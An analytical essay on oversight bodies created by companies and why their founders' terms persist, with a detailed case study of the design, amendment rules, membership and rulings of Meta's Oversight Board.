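# Oversight bodies created by companies, and how long their founders' terms last

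## What it means for a founder's framing to last

Companies under public pressure sometimes set up a separate body to judge, advise or coordinate them. The founder, which may be one company or a group, writes the body's first rules, chooses its first members and pays for its work. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The founder benefits from such a body largely because outsiders believe it can act against the founder's wishes, yet the founder decides almost everything about it at the start. Years later, much of what the founder wrote remains in force, even if the first members have left and the legal form has changed.

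A founder's terms may last for any of three reasons. The founder may still hold control. The body may have inherited habits and members that now perpetuate themselves, so the terms would survive even if the founder lost interest. Or the people who joined may have agreed with the terms from the start. Anyone who wants to change the body needs to know which reason applies, because removing the founder's veto achieves little if the members would have kept the same rules anyway.

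### Why companies create such bodies

A company that lets a panel of respected outsiders settle a contested question shares the blame for the answer, instead of taking all of it, and gains from the panel's reputation. It may also hope that legislators will leave its industry alone if the industry appears to have rules already. The last motive is to share costs, since rival firms often need the same thing, such as a test method or research on a shared hazard, and none wants to pay for it on behalf of the others. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, makes the general point that private actors produce too little of a good that people can enjoy without paying for it. A joint body funded by membership fees is one way around this problem.

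These motives require different amounts of independence. Legitimacy requires a body that can rule against the company now and then. A visible body may be enough to hold off a regulator, and cost-sharing requires no independence.

The bodies also differ in what they do:

- An advisory body gives opinions that the company may ignore.
- An adjudicating body decides cases, and the company promises to carry out the decisions.
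- A coordinating body brings firms together to agree on practices or pool information, and its members are often the firms whose conduct is in question.
- A director-appointing body chooses some or all of the people on the company's own board.

An advisory body that defies its founder causes the founder some embarrassment, but a body that appoints directors could in principle change who runs the company. Founders would probably guard their terms more closely when they have more to lose from defiance.

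People often confuse two kinds of independence. Formal independence is legal separation from the founder, through a separate legal entity, a trust, or a board the founder cannot dismiss. Decisional independence is the freedom to decide a case against the founder without penalty. A body can have one without the other, and even a body with both may be unable to change any part of its own charter.

### Six elements and a test for escape

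A body's founding framing is the set of terms its founder gives it at the start. Dividing these terms into six elements makes it possible to compare bodies as different as a tribunal and a trade association.

| Element | What it covers | An example of change |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The questions the body may take up | The body begins to hear a class of disputes that the founder had kept out |
| Members | Who sits, and who chooses their successors | Sitting members take over appointments from the founder |
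| Agenda | Which of the permitted questions the body pursues | The body turns from technical guidance to the founder's own products |
| Standards | The principles by which the body judges | An outside code replaces the founder's rules as the yardstick |
| Money | Who pays, how much, for how long and on what conditions | The body finds income that the founder cannot cut off |
| Amendment rule | Who must agree before the governing documents can change | The body gains the power to amend without the founder |

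Each element can end up in one of three states: unchanged, changed with the founder's consent, or changed without it. A founder that could veto a change but lets it through has consented, even if reluctantly. An element may remain unchanged after a hard fight or because nobody tried to change it, and only the first case gives much evidence about who holds power.

Escape is a lasting change, to one of the six elements, that the founder did not want and cannot reverse alone. A single ruling against the company does not qualify, because it shows decisional independence but leaves the terms unchanged. An expansion that the founder welcomed may matter a great deal to the public, but it only extends the founder's framing. A change that the founder resisted but could undo at the next budget round does not qualify either. The founder's wishes are the hardest part to establish, since companies seldom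 announce that they have lost an argument and often praise a reform they opposed. Drafts, votes, resignations and attempts at reversal are better evidence than press statements.

### Causes that continue and causes that lie in the past

The idea that beginnings leave a lasting mark on an organisation is called imprinting, a term from the study of animals. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz found that goslings, after being separated from both him and their mother, reliably followed whichever of the two they had met first after hatching. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, traces the use of the idea in social science to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that organisations reflect the ways of organising people that were available when they were founded, and tend to keep them.

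Stinchcombe's essay *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986) takes the urban building trade as an example. Specialised crafts, subcontractors, craft unions and a contract between builder and customer took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution, and the trade kept them. Stinchcombe says this arrangement lasted because it suits the problems of building and because tradition and vested interest protect it. Both reasons could apply to a company's oversight body. Members may keep a narrow remit because it works, even if neither the founder's influence nor inertia plays a part.

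The three explanations depend on a distinction that Stinchcombe also drew, between constant and historical causes. A constant cause produces its effect again each year. If a company renews a body's budget every January on the understanding that the body will stay within its remit, that condition keeps the remit in place, whatever happened at the founding. A historical cause operated only once, and something else has sustained its effect since. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, credit Stinchcombe with the self-replicating causal loop that makes this possible. In an oversight body, for example, the founder might pick the first members, who then settle what makes a suitable colleague. That standard would bring in more members of the same kind without further action by the founder.

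*Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) lists constant causes among the rival explanations a researcher has to examine before attributing anything to a legacy. This advice fits company-created oversight bodies well because their founders, unlike those of most old institutions, usually still exist and still fund them.

### Increasing returns

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later alternatives harder to reach, even after the original cause has gone. Pierson ties it to increasing returns: each step along a path makes another step the same way more likely, because switching gets harder. Suppose an urn holds one black ball and one red, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour until the urn is full. The final mix could be nearly all red, nearly all black or anything between, and nobody can predict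 it at the outset. The mix does settle, at a level mainly determined by the early draws. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

Pierson takes from the economist W. Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern in technology, and argues that institutions often meet them. All four have plausible counterparts in an oversight body. Set-up costs are high because somebody has to build a procedure for handling cases and train staff to run it. Learning has an effect because members become expert in the questions the remit allows but not in others. Coordination has an effect when companies organise their own compliance work around the body's standards. Expectations adapt when campaigners stop raising a subject because they believe the body will never address it. *Path dependency and contingency*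 (2012) adds the power of people and organisations with a stake in the first choice, and concludes that reversing that choice is possible but difficult and uncommon.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged this reasoning, arguing that markets make avoidable lock-in rare because investors who foresee the better long-run option will back it and profit. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one. That reply seems right for oversight bodies. A better-designed rival to an existing board would have no obvious source of income, and it would need the cooperation of the company it was meant to oversee.

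### Why continuing control is a different thing

A founding term can last a long time without being path dependent. Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, think that researchers apply the concept far too often. They would keep it for processes that are both self-reinforcing and endogenous, meaning that earlier stages of the process itself, not an outside force, limit today's choices. A founding term fails the second requirement if the founder still appoints members, approves the budget or vetoes amendments, because the pressure that keeps it in place is current and comes from outside the body.

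To tell inheritance from control, suppose the founder stopped caring what the body did but kept paying for it and left every document unchanged. Little would change if the body had inherited the founder's terms. If the founder's control had been holding them in place, members would begin to depart from them as they discovered that nobody objected.

A founder's veto over amendments falls awkwardly between inheritance and control. The body inherits the veto, because the founder wrote the amendment rule at the start. But the veto restrains the body only while the founder is willing to use it, so a term that lasts because the founder would refuse to change it counts as control, no matter when the clause was written. If members no longer propose changes because the founder refused one years ago and they decided it was not worth trying again, both causes are at work.

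Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist, finds the technological model of path dependence a poor guide to politics for two other reasons. In *Historical Institutionalism* (1999) she calls it too contingent, because political choices rarely start from a blank slate, and too deterministic, because it gives the losers no further role. A firm that bets on the wrong keyboard goes out of business, but people who lose a political fight are still around afterwards, and they may wait for a better chance or work inside the institution for ends its designers never intended.

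The first complaint clearly holds for company bodies, which are founded deliberately, often after months of criticism and legal drafting. The second holds less well because membership is voluntary, and a member who loses an argument can resign without losing much personally. Losers in such a body do often disappear, as they do in the keyboard story, and each departure leaves the remaining members more content with the terms. A resignation can therefore embarrass the founder while also strengthening the founder's framing.

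### How terms change while the text stands

There are other possibilities besides lock-in and rupture. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of change, following a scheme that Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen set out in 2005. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, while the other three types leave the original rules in place.

Layering adds new rules on top of existing ones or beside them. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private schemes, hoping the balance would shift toward these over time. Drift happens when a rule's effect changes because circumstances have changed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its rural advantage partly by declining to reapportion parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities. Conversion puts an old rule to a new use. The YMCA went from a mainly religious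 mission to broad community work under new leaders. A more striking example is the American Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and expansive court rulings turned a weak statute into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rules can block change and whether the rules leave much discretion to those who interpret or enforce them.

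| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

A company that has kept a veto over its body's charter belongs in the upper row. Drift there will tend to favour the founder. If the company's business moves into products that the remit does not mention, the body's reach shrinks without any amendment. Layering usually needs the founder's consent. Conversion offers the body its best chance of escaping the founder's terms, but under the scheme it is unlikely when the veto is strong, because Mahoney and Thelen assume that a veto can reach the way people apply rules as well as their wording. An adjudicating body may be an exception, because its founder can keep the power to block amendments while promising to obey decisions, which leaves the members to interpret a text that they cannot rewrite. Whether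 this freedom to interpret is enough to change a remit or a standard permanently is an empirical question.

A term can also outlast its purpose. Mahoney and Thelen cite work by Alan Jacobs on American Social Security, which Franklin Roosevelt financed through workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, the same provision protected the programme against conservatives who wanted to cut it. The six elements cover whether a founder's terms survive, but terms that survive may come to serve someone else's purposes.

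### An illustrative board

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method of choosing members matters. A board has 20 seats, all held at first by people who share the founder's view, and 4 seats turn over each year. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of members who hold that view after *t* years, so that *s*(0) = 1, and assume that those who leave are a fair sample of the board.

In the first version, successors come from a pool in which 30% share the founder's view. Each year four fifths of the seats carry over and one fifth go to people from the pool:

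*s*(*t*+1) = 0.8 *s*(*t*) + 0.2 × 0.3

The share of members who hold the founder's view approaches 0.3, and its distance from 0.3 shrinks by a fifth every year, so *s*(*t*) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^*t*. It falls below half in year six and is about 39% after nine years.

In the second version the board is self-perpetuating, meaning that sitting members choose their successors, and they lean towards people like themselves. Each pick gives 80% weight to the board's own mix and 20% to the pool:

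*s*(*t*+1) = 0.8 *s*(*t*) + 0.2 × [0.8 *s*(*t*) + 0.2 × 0.3] = 0.96 *s*(*t*) + 0.012

Now *s*(*t*) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.96^*t*. After nine years, 78.5% of the board still holds the founder's view, and the majority lasts until year 31, even though the founder has played no part since the first day. If the longest-serving members always left first, the whole founding group would be gone after five years, but about 68% of the board would still hold the founder's view after nine, so the result does not depend on a few original members refusing to leave.

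Strictly speaking, this is imprinting, not lock-in, because both boards are moving toward 30%, though the starting mix affects the second for far longer. In Pierson's urn, the effects of early accidents never disappear. The same would happen on the board only if members copied themselves exactly, with 100% weight on the existing mix, in which case no dissenter would ever join.

Self-selection can produce the same figures without any inheritance. Suppose a neutral committee sends invitations at random to the original pool, where 30% share the founder's view. Everyone who shares it accepts, but only one in seven critics does, perhaps because the rest do not want to lend the company their names. Of every 100 people invited, 30 supporters and 10 critics accept, so three quarters of new members share the founder's view.

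| Years since founding | Picks from the 30% pool | Picks weighted 80% to the sitting board | Neutral invitations that most critics decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 87% | 83% |
| 9 | 39% | 78% | 78% |
| 20 | 31% | 61% | 75% |

At nine years the last two columns are indistinguishable. A founder that still made the appointments and gave three of the four vacancies each year to sympathisers would produce exactly the final column. Counting who sits on a board is therefore not enough to distinguish control, inheritance and agreement, at least in the first decade or so. Nomination records can show whether the founder or the sitting members proposed each newcomer. Refusals would be the best evidence of self-selection, but they are the hardest to find because people who turn down a seat rarely announce it.

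## Meta's Oversight Board: who designed it and who chose its members

The comparison with a court came from Noah Feldman, who teaches constitutional law at Harvard. On 30 January 2018 he sent a short memo proposing a Supreme Court for Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. His close friend Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, passed the memo to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. In April Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he could imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", whose members would not work for Facebook and would make the final decision on what speech was acceptable.

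*The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), by the law professor Kate Klonick, is the fullest account of what followed. Klonick observed the Facebook team that built the board, recorded her interviews and took no money from the company, though she suspects that Facebook gave her access partly because her work might win over influential readers. She shows that others had the same idea as Feldman. Academics and civil liberties groups had drafted the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to consider independent external review. Facebook had also begun its own work, and in January 2018 it hired Brent Harris, the consultant who came to lead the project.

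Feldman and Zuckerberg wanted somewhat different things. In his memos, Feldman treated the court as a counterweight to censorship that would protect speech a platform might otherwise remove. Zuckerberg stressed independence and procedure. When he announced the board in November 2018, he wrote that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own. He did not yet know how to choose the members, how to keep them independent, how people would petition them or how they would pick cases. A board designed around independence and procedure could apply strict or lax rules equally well.

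The founding documents include both aims. The board's stated purpose is to protect free expression, and it must pay particular attention to how removing a post affects that freedom under human rights norms. But the board judges every case by Facebook's own content policies and values, which the company can rewrite at any time. Klonick points out that Facebook is the defendant in every case, so it writes the rules it is judged by, which few defendants do.

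### The consultation

In January 2019 Facebook published a draft charter and started asking for opinions. It held six large workshops, in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin, along with smaller meetings. About 650 people from 88 countries attended, and another 1,206 answered an online questionnaire. The first workshop began badly because the organisers wanted participants to tell them what the board should be, but the participants expected the organisers to explain it. From then on, each table acted as a panel and decided two hypothetical cases.

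Facebook also used the workshops to look for potential board members. Its employees sat at the tables and noted who listened, who handled hostile opinions well and who was willing to change their mind. Participants voted on each case before and after the discussion, so staff could see whose views had changed. Facebook was therefore looking for a certain temperament before the board had any members. This is a sensible way to find good judges, but it also favours people who are comfortable deliberating within rules someone else wrote.

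The consultation changed some of the board's procedures. Facebook's staff had leaned against requiring a panel member from the region where a case arose, but restored the requirement because people kept asking for it. They also gave the power to remove members to a trust after participants objected to Facebook holding it. Facebook did not give way on the choice of the first members, although participants at all six workshops proposed a separate selection committee. In *Capturing Feedback* (2019), a point-by-point reply to the consultation, the company answered that someone would still have to select the selectors, so it would name a small first group itself. The objection is fair, but even a committee chosen by Facebook would have put some distance between the company and the board from the first day.

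### What the board could review

Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter*, published in September 2019, allowed both the person who posted something and a person who had reported it to ask the board for a review once they had exhausted Facebook's own appeals. Since people who report a post have reason to appeal only if Facebook leaves it up, the wording covered posts left up as well as posts taken down.

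The bylaws, which followed on 28 January 2020, were much narrower. Facebook (2020) explained that cases would at first involve only individual pieces of content that it had removed. Appeals about posts left up would come "in the future", as would appeals about advertisements, groups, pages, events and whole profiles. The bylaws gave no date for these additions, which would depend on Facebook's technical progress. They excluded Marketplace listings, fundraisers, dating profiles, private messages and spam, along with WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram's direct messages and the Oculus headset service. They also excluded decisions about intellectual property or other legal obligations.

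The bylaws did not mention ranking, which is how Facebook's software decides how many people see a post. The reply to the consultation had suggested that the board might in time rule on "downranking", which means showing a post to fewer people without deleting it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020), in *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws*, called the omission a loophole, because Facebook could keep a hard case from the board by downranking it. The board could at first review only removals, which she compared to a tennis match in which players may challenge a ball called out but never one called in. Many of Facebook's worst controversies had concerned material it left up, including hate speech in Myanmar and a doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. On a call with reporters, Facebook defended the limit partly by citing its commitment to free expression. Whatever the technical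 reasons for the limit, it fitted Feldman's idea of a check on censorship fairly well.

Some of these limits proved temporary, but the bylaws that the Oversight Board published in June 2025 still listed user appeals about advertisements, pages, groups and profiles as something for the future.

The board received considerable power within its remit. It chooses its own cases. Its ruling on a post binds Facebook unless obeying would break the law, and Facebook has seven days to carry it out. If identical posts exist in a similar context, Facebook decides whether acting on them too is technically and operationally feasible. The board's policy recommendations do not bind Facebook, but it must respond to them publicly. The deadline for responding was originally 30 days and is 60 days under the 2025 bylaws.

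Under the 2019 charter, the board controlled its agenda except that it had to accept urgent cases sent by Facebook. The February 2023 charter lets the co-chairs refuse these cases (Oversight Board, 2023). The change gave the board more freedom, but Facebook had to agree to it, so it does not count as an escape from the founder's terms.

### The trust and its company

Facebook did not want to pay board members directly. On 16 October 2019 it signed an agreement in Delaware creating the Oversight Board Trust, with a bank's trust company, Brown Brothers Harriman, as corporate trustee. The trust owns a limited liability company, Oversight Board LLC. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) lists the trust as the company's only initial member and Facebook as the "settlor", the legal term for whoever sets up a trust. Facebook funds the trust, and the trust funds the LLC, which pays the board members and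 employs the staff. Facebook contracts with the LLC for the board's services.

The team had considered two ways to fund the board. Yearly grants would have let Facebook check whether the board was worth the money, but the trustees would have had to ask for more every year. An endowment would have freed the board from ever having to ask again, but Facebook would have risked permanently funding something that did not work. As a compromise, Facebook made an irrevocable grant of $130 million, meant to last about six years. During that period, the company could not punish an unwelcome ruling by taking the money back, but any further funding depended on a new decision by the company.

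The trustees are the weak point in the board's separation from Facebook, because they approve its budget and formally appoint its members, and Facebook appoints them. According to Klonick, they serve five-year terms and are paid $200,000 a year. They owe their legal duties to the trust's purpose, not to Facebook, and the agreement describes protecting the board members' independent judgment as a vital part of their role. Still, Facebook also chooses the chairperson from among them. Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) allows it to withdraw that title only if the chairperson has failed to follow the rules of the role and the corporate trustee consents.

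The trust was slow to gain individual trustees. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced a search for at least three that December. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2020) shows that the bank was still standing in as the initial individual trustee on 31 March 2020, only weeks before the first board members were due.

By April 2025 the board had six trustees, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. They included Stephen Neal, a lawyer and the chairperson; Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court; and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. Post had attended the first of Facebook's expert meetings about the board, at its headquarters in October 2018. His move from adviser to trustee shows how someone consulted about the terms could later help to administer them, though it is not a sign of bias.

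### Who can change the rules

When Facebook released the charter, it was still drafting the bylaws on the board's behalf. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, Harris promised on the company's behalf that "ultimately the board alone will have the ability to change them." The bylaws, released four months later, let the board change only part of the text on its own.

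The charter is harder to change. Under Article 6, an amendment needs the support of more than half of the individual trustees, more than half of the board's members, and Facebook itself, so the trustees, the board and Facebook can each block a change. The 2023 charter keeps this rule and adds that nobody can increase the duties of a trustee or a manager of the LLC without that person's approval.

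The bylaws have a different rule for each part. In the June 2025 version, the "individual managers" are the individual trustees acting as managers of the LLC.

| What would change | Who makes the change | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | Trustees, Meta and the board together | A majority of the individual trustees, Meta, and a majority of the board |
| Bylaws on members, staff and communications (Article 1, except Section 3) | Two thirds of the board | The individual managers |
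| Bylaws on how the board handles cases (Article 1, Section 3) | Two thirds of the board | Meta and the individual managers |
| Bylaws on Meta's duties and the excluded content (Article 2) | Meta, after consulting the board and the individual managers | The individual managers, and two thirds of the board if it would lose an authority |
| Bylaws on what users may appeal (Article 3) | Meta, after consulting the board and the individual managers | The individual managers |
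| Bylaws on the trust and the LLC (Article 4) | The individual managers | Meta and the corporate trustee |
| The code of conduct | The individual managers | Meta, for the rules on conflicts of interest, government officials and disqualification |
| The amendment rule for the bylaws (Article 5) | The individual managers, after consulting the board and Meta | Meta, if it would lose an authority |

Meta can amend Article 3, which covers the board's remit, "after consulting with the board and the individual managers". The managers must then consent, but the board has no vote. If the members wanted to hear appeals about advertising, they could ask for the change, argue for it and publish their reasons, but they could not make it themselves.

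The last row of the table shows a less obvious weakness. The board's main safeguard in the bylaws is that Meta needs the consent of two thirds of the board to take away one of the board's powers under Article 2. But that rule is in Article 5, which the individual managers, whom Meta selected, can amend after only consulting the board. Meta can veto such an amendment if it would take away one of Meta's own powers, but the board has no matching veto. The managers would still be limited by the charter, which no bylaw may contradict.

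The trustees have gained power over changes to the bylaws. In the October 2022 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2022), two thirds of the board could change its rules on membership, staff and communications without separate consent from the trustees. Facebook could change its own article after consultation, unless the change removed a power from the board. By June 2025, both kinds of change needed the individual managers' consent. Under the newer text, nobody may withhold consent unreasonably, which gives the board a new argument against a refusal.

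Nobody has the job of deciding what counts as unreasonable. Douek noted in 2020 that the documents named no one to interpret the charter or to judge whether a party was refusing an amendment in bad faith. She looked forward to the board's own *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the American Supreme Court established its power to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. If the board claimed the right to interpret its charter, it could widen its remit without an amendment, but it would then have to persuade Meta to go along.

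The trust agreement, which Meta helps to control, outranks even the charter. If the governing documents conflict, the 2025 bylaws rank the trust agreement first, the LLC agreement second, the charter third and the bylaws last. In a deed published by the Oversight Board (2023), the individual trustees amended the trust agreement with the signed consent of the corporate trustee and Meta. Board members had no part in that deed. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) contained a section on actions that require the settlor's consent, and so does the December 2025 agreement from the Oversight Board (2026).

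### How members got their seats

Facebook picked four co-chairs: Catalina Botero-Marino, a Colombian lawyer and former free-speech rapporteur for the Inter-American human rights system; Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia; Michael McConnell, a former American federal judge; and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. The co-chairs and Facebook then chose the other members. In May 2020 they announced a board of 20, including the co-chairs. One member, Nicolas Suzor, was an Australian academic who had helped to draft the Santa Clara Principles and had called for outside review of platforms before Facebook offered him a seat.

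Facebook was involved in selecting members for longer than planned. The team had intended to step back once it could announce 11 to 15 members. By March 2020, officials expected a first group "in the twenties" and told Klonick that Facebook might not step back after the announcement. The charter allowed this, because Facebook and the co-chairs were to fill "the remainder of the board seats" and nobody had fixed how many seats that was. Klonick thought the longer involvement posed a serious risk to the board's independence of mind.

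Under the 2025 bylaws, the board's membership committee interviews candidates, sometimes with the help of a search firm, and proposes a list to the whole board. The individual managers then have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority. Meta and members of the public can also suggest candidates. The board is close to self-perpetuating, but managers chosen by Meta can reject its candidates. At a workshop on the charter in August 2019, several experts warned Facebook that people tend to select others like themselves.

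Members serve three-year terms and may stay for up to nine years. Renewal is automatic for those who want it and have fulfilled their contracts. On a board of 20, the nine-year limit by itself forces only about two replacements a year, so the people Facebook helped to choose could remain a large bloc for most of a decade.

The trustees can remove a member only for breaching the code of conduct, not for how the member decided a case. They can act on their own or after the board requests a removal by a two-thirds vote. Facebook has no formal role in removals. Douek worried that the code, which refers to "morality", was broad enough to serve as a pretext for removing a member.

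### Forty seats, then 26, then 20

The 2019 charter described a fully staffed board as "likely to be forty members", and Harris announced a commitment to select 40. The board never reached that size. The February 2023 charter made 40 the maximum, and that same year the plan changed to stopping at 26. In July 2026 the board had 20 members, the same number it started with. The trust's limit on individual trustees has also fallen, from 11 to six.

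Douek has said that by not expanding, the board kept the power of its first members undiluted. If the board had grown to 40 and kept all 20 original members, they would have held half the votes, one short of the majority needed to approve a new member. On a board of 26, they would have held 77%, enough to approve every newcomer and to change their own rules, which takes two thirds, without any newcomer's vote. Each member also hears more cases on a smaller board. A standard panel has five members, so the average member would hear a quarter of the cases on a board of 20 and an eighth on a board of 40.

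The smaller board protected the first members' influence over their colleagues and successors, but only while those first members stayed. This effect does not reveal anyone's motive, since the bylaws let the board adjust its size to its workload, and a smaller board costs less. Adding members would not have changed what needs Meta's consent.

Some of that group did leave. Pamela Karlan, a Stanford law professor, left in early 2021 to join the Justice Department under President Biden. Among the staff, Thomas Hughes, the first director of the board's administration, went on to run Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under European law. Neither left in protest, but two cases are too few to show that nobody ever resigned over the board's terms. No member could reach the nine-year limit before 2029, so every member who had left by July 2026 did so for some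 other reason.

### The early critics and the designers' reply

Criticism of the board began before its first ruling. When the charter appeared, the think tank New America objected that it required no regular reporting. New America's *Facebook's Final Charter for Its Content Oversight Board Takes Encouraging Steps* asked for at least an annual report on the board's work, and the bylaws later required one. The request was procedural, and Facebook could grant it without giving up much.

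*Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), by the American campaign group Accountable Tech, was much harsher. It accused Facebook of missing its deadlines, narrowing the board's purview, undermining its independence and weakening its authority. The first two charges are plainly right. Facebook missed Zuckerberg's target of having the board in place by the end of 2019, and the bylaws postponed appeals that the charter had seemed to allow. Facebook's extended role in choosing members gives some support to the third charge. The fourth is the least convincing, because the bylaws preserved the charter's promise to obey rulings on individual posts.

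In September 2020 another group of critics set up a rival, the "Real Facebook Oversight Board". Its members included Shoshana Zuboff, the author of a well-known book on surveillance by technology companies, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The official board had not yet decided a case, and the critics wanted public scrutiny of Facebook before the American election that November. Their board could not see Facebook's files or restore or remove posts, but Facebook had no say in its membership or agenda.

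The designers of the official board replied that a sham would have been useless to Facebook, because the company wanted legitimacy and people would grant it only to a board that was really independent. This is a good argument about the parts of the design that Facebook could not easily undo, such as the irrevocable grant, the binding rulings and the ban on removing members for their decisions. It is weaker for the amendment rule, because a board can earn public trust by overruling the company on particular posts even while the company controls which kinds of decision users may appeal.

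## Meta's Oversight Board: how it has used and widened its powers

The founding documents named nobody to interpret the charter, so the board took on the task itself in January 2021, in one of its first decisions. The case concerned an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, which Instagram's automated systems had wrongly removed as forbidden nudity. The user appealed. After the board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, admitted its mistake and restored it. Meta then argued that the board should therefore drop the case.

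The board refused, telling Meta that it had misread the charter, which Meta had written. The board reasoned that letting Meta stop a review by correcting whatever error the board had just pointed out would "integrate the Board inappropriately to Facebook's internal process and undermine the Board's independence". Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, likens the ruling to a mootness doctrine, the rules a court uses to decide whether to hear a dispute that has already been resolved. Because it kept the case, the board could question Meta about its software, and it went on to recommend that Meta let people appeal automated decisions to a human reviewer.

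The ruling mattered because Meta turned out to concede often. In 2022 the board shortlisted 50 cases, and in 32 of them Meta decided on review that its original decision had been wrong. Under Meta's reading of the charter, it could have taken those 32 cases away from the board by admitting its errors. Some of them are especially useful to review, because a mistake that nobody noticed until the board asked may be one that Meta's systems make thousands of times.

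This ruling is the closest the board has come to escaping its founder's terms. Meta argued against it, the board has kept to it, and Meta cannot rewrite the charter unless a majority of the board agrees. But the ruling settled an unclear provision rather than overturning a clear one, and it works only as long as Meta keeps answering the board's questions.

### Human rights law as a second yardstick

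The board's charter mentions human rights norms, and its bylaws mention international human rights standards, in addition to Meta's own rules. Neither directs the board to apply international human rights law itself, but the board has cited that law in every decision Douek examined and treats it as its main authority.

The board usually applies a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that limits how far states may restrict speech. A restriction must rest on a clear and public rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The board first justified the test by citing a UN expert who had urged platforms to adopt it and Meta's voluntary promise to respect human rights. In later decisions it has mostly explained that it used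 the same test in all the earlier ones.

In May 2021 the board used this law against one of Meta's rules. Meta had removed a comment in which a supporter of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The board accepted that the comment broke Meta's rule against bullying, but ordered Meta to restore it because the rule restricted expression more than human rights standards allow. As Douek points out, the board had used outside norms to overrule the company that created it.

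This partly changed the standards by which the board judges, adding human rights law to Meta's rules without replacing them. Meta had to restore the comment but could still decide whether to rewrite the bullying rule. Meta probably did not object to the new standard, since it had publicly endorsed the UN principles on business and human rights, so the change does not count as an escape.

Douek doubts that the new standard constrains anyone, including the board. The treaty binds states, which can imprison people. A company cannot, but it has business interests, and it has tools that no government has, such as limiting one feature of an account. The board said in an early decision that its "principal task" was to work out what human rights law requires of a company, but Douek finds that it has hardly tried. In a case about Zwarte Piet, a Dutch tradition that involves blackface, a majority let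 Meta ban such images while accepting that a state could not. The majority did not explain which difference between a company and a state made the ban acceptable.

Three rulings on warning screens, which cover a disturbing image until the user clicks through, illustrate her point. In June 2022 the board approved a screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan because it placed no undue burden on viewers. Five months later it rejected a screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Ukraine because the screen inhibited free expression. In June 2023 it approved one over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. The Ukrainian photograph was less graphic, which may reconcile the rulings, but the board did not discuss the first ruling in the second and mentioned the difference only briefly in the third. Such a flexible standard gives the members a great deal of freedom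 but gives Meta little help in predicting what they will accept.

### Recommendations larger than Meta expected

The charter lets the board add policy advice to its rulings, and the board has done so in every case. Early in 2021 Meta said that the recommendations "go beyond the policy guidance that we first anticipated", and that several would take months or years of investment. The board's focus had also begun to shift. Its first decisions depended on details such as the translation of a phrase or what a user had meant, but in later ones the board treated a single error as a possible sign of a fault in Meta's systems.

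Some of this advice led to changes that campaigners had sought for years. At the board's request, Meta commissioned an outside study of how it had moderated Israeli and Palestinian content during the fighting of May 2021. The study found that Meta appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, partly because it lacked staff with the right language skills. Meta also agreed to tell users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. Other recommendations were more routine. The board had to press Meta to translate its rules into Punjabi, and in another case it found that Meta had lost track of an internal policy exception for three years.

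Meta declined some of the most sensitive requests. It would not carry out a real review of its part in spreading false claims of election fraud before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or publish a dedicated report on how it enforced its rules during the pandemic.

The board thus came to use its modest advisory power to question whole systems, without any amendment to the charter. This resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. Meta could not end the practice alone, but it had little reason to try, since it could refuse any recommendation it found too burdensome.

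### Who agreed to a wider remit

On 13 April 2021 Meta announced that users could now appeal its decisions to leave posts up. The bylaws had only postponed such appeals, so Meta was carrying out its own plan late.

The new appeals changed the results little. By mid-2023, according to Douek, the board had concluded only eight times that a post should come down. In all but three of the cases where it changed the outcome, it ordered Meta to restore a post. The board continued to act mainly as the check on censorship that Feldman had wanted, even after Meta removed the limit that had forced it into that role. Its members may agree with Feldman, but people whose posts were removed may also be the most likely to appeal, which would give the board more such cases to choose from.

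Later additions to the Oversight Board's scope also depended on Meta, which controls the bylaws on user appeals. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's account of its first five years, lists warning screens and Threads, Meta's newer platform, as extensions of its scope. It describes no dispute over either addition.

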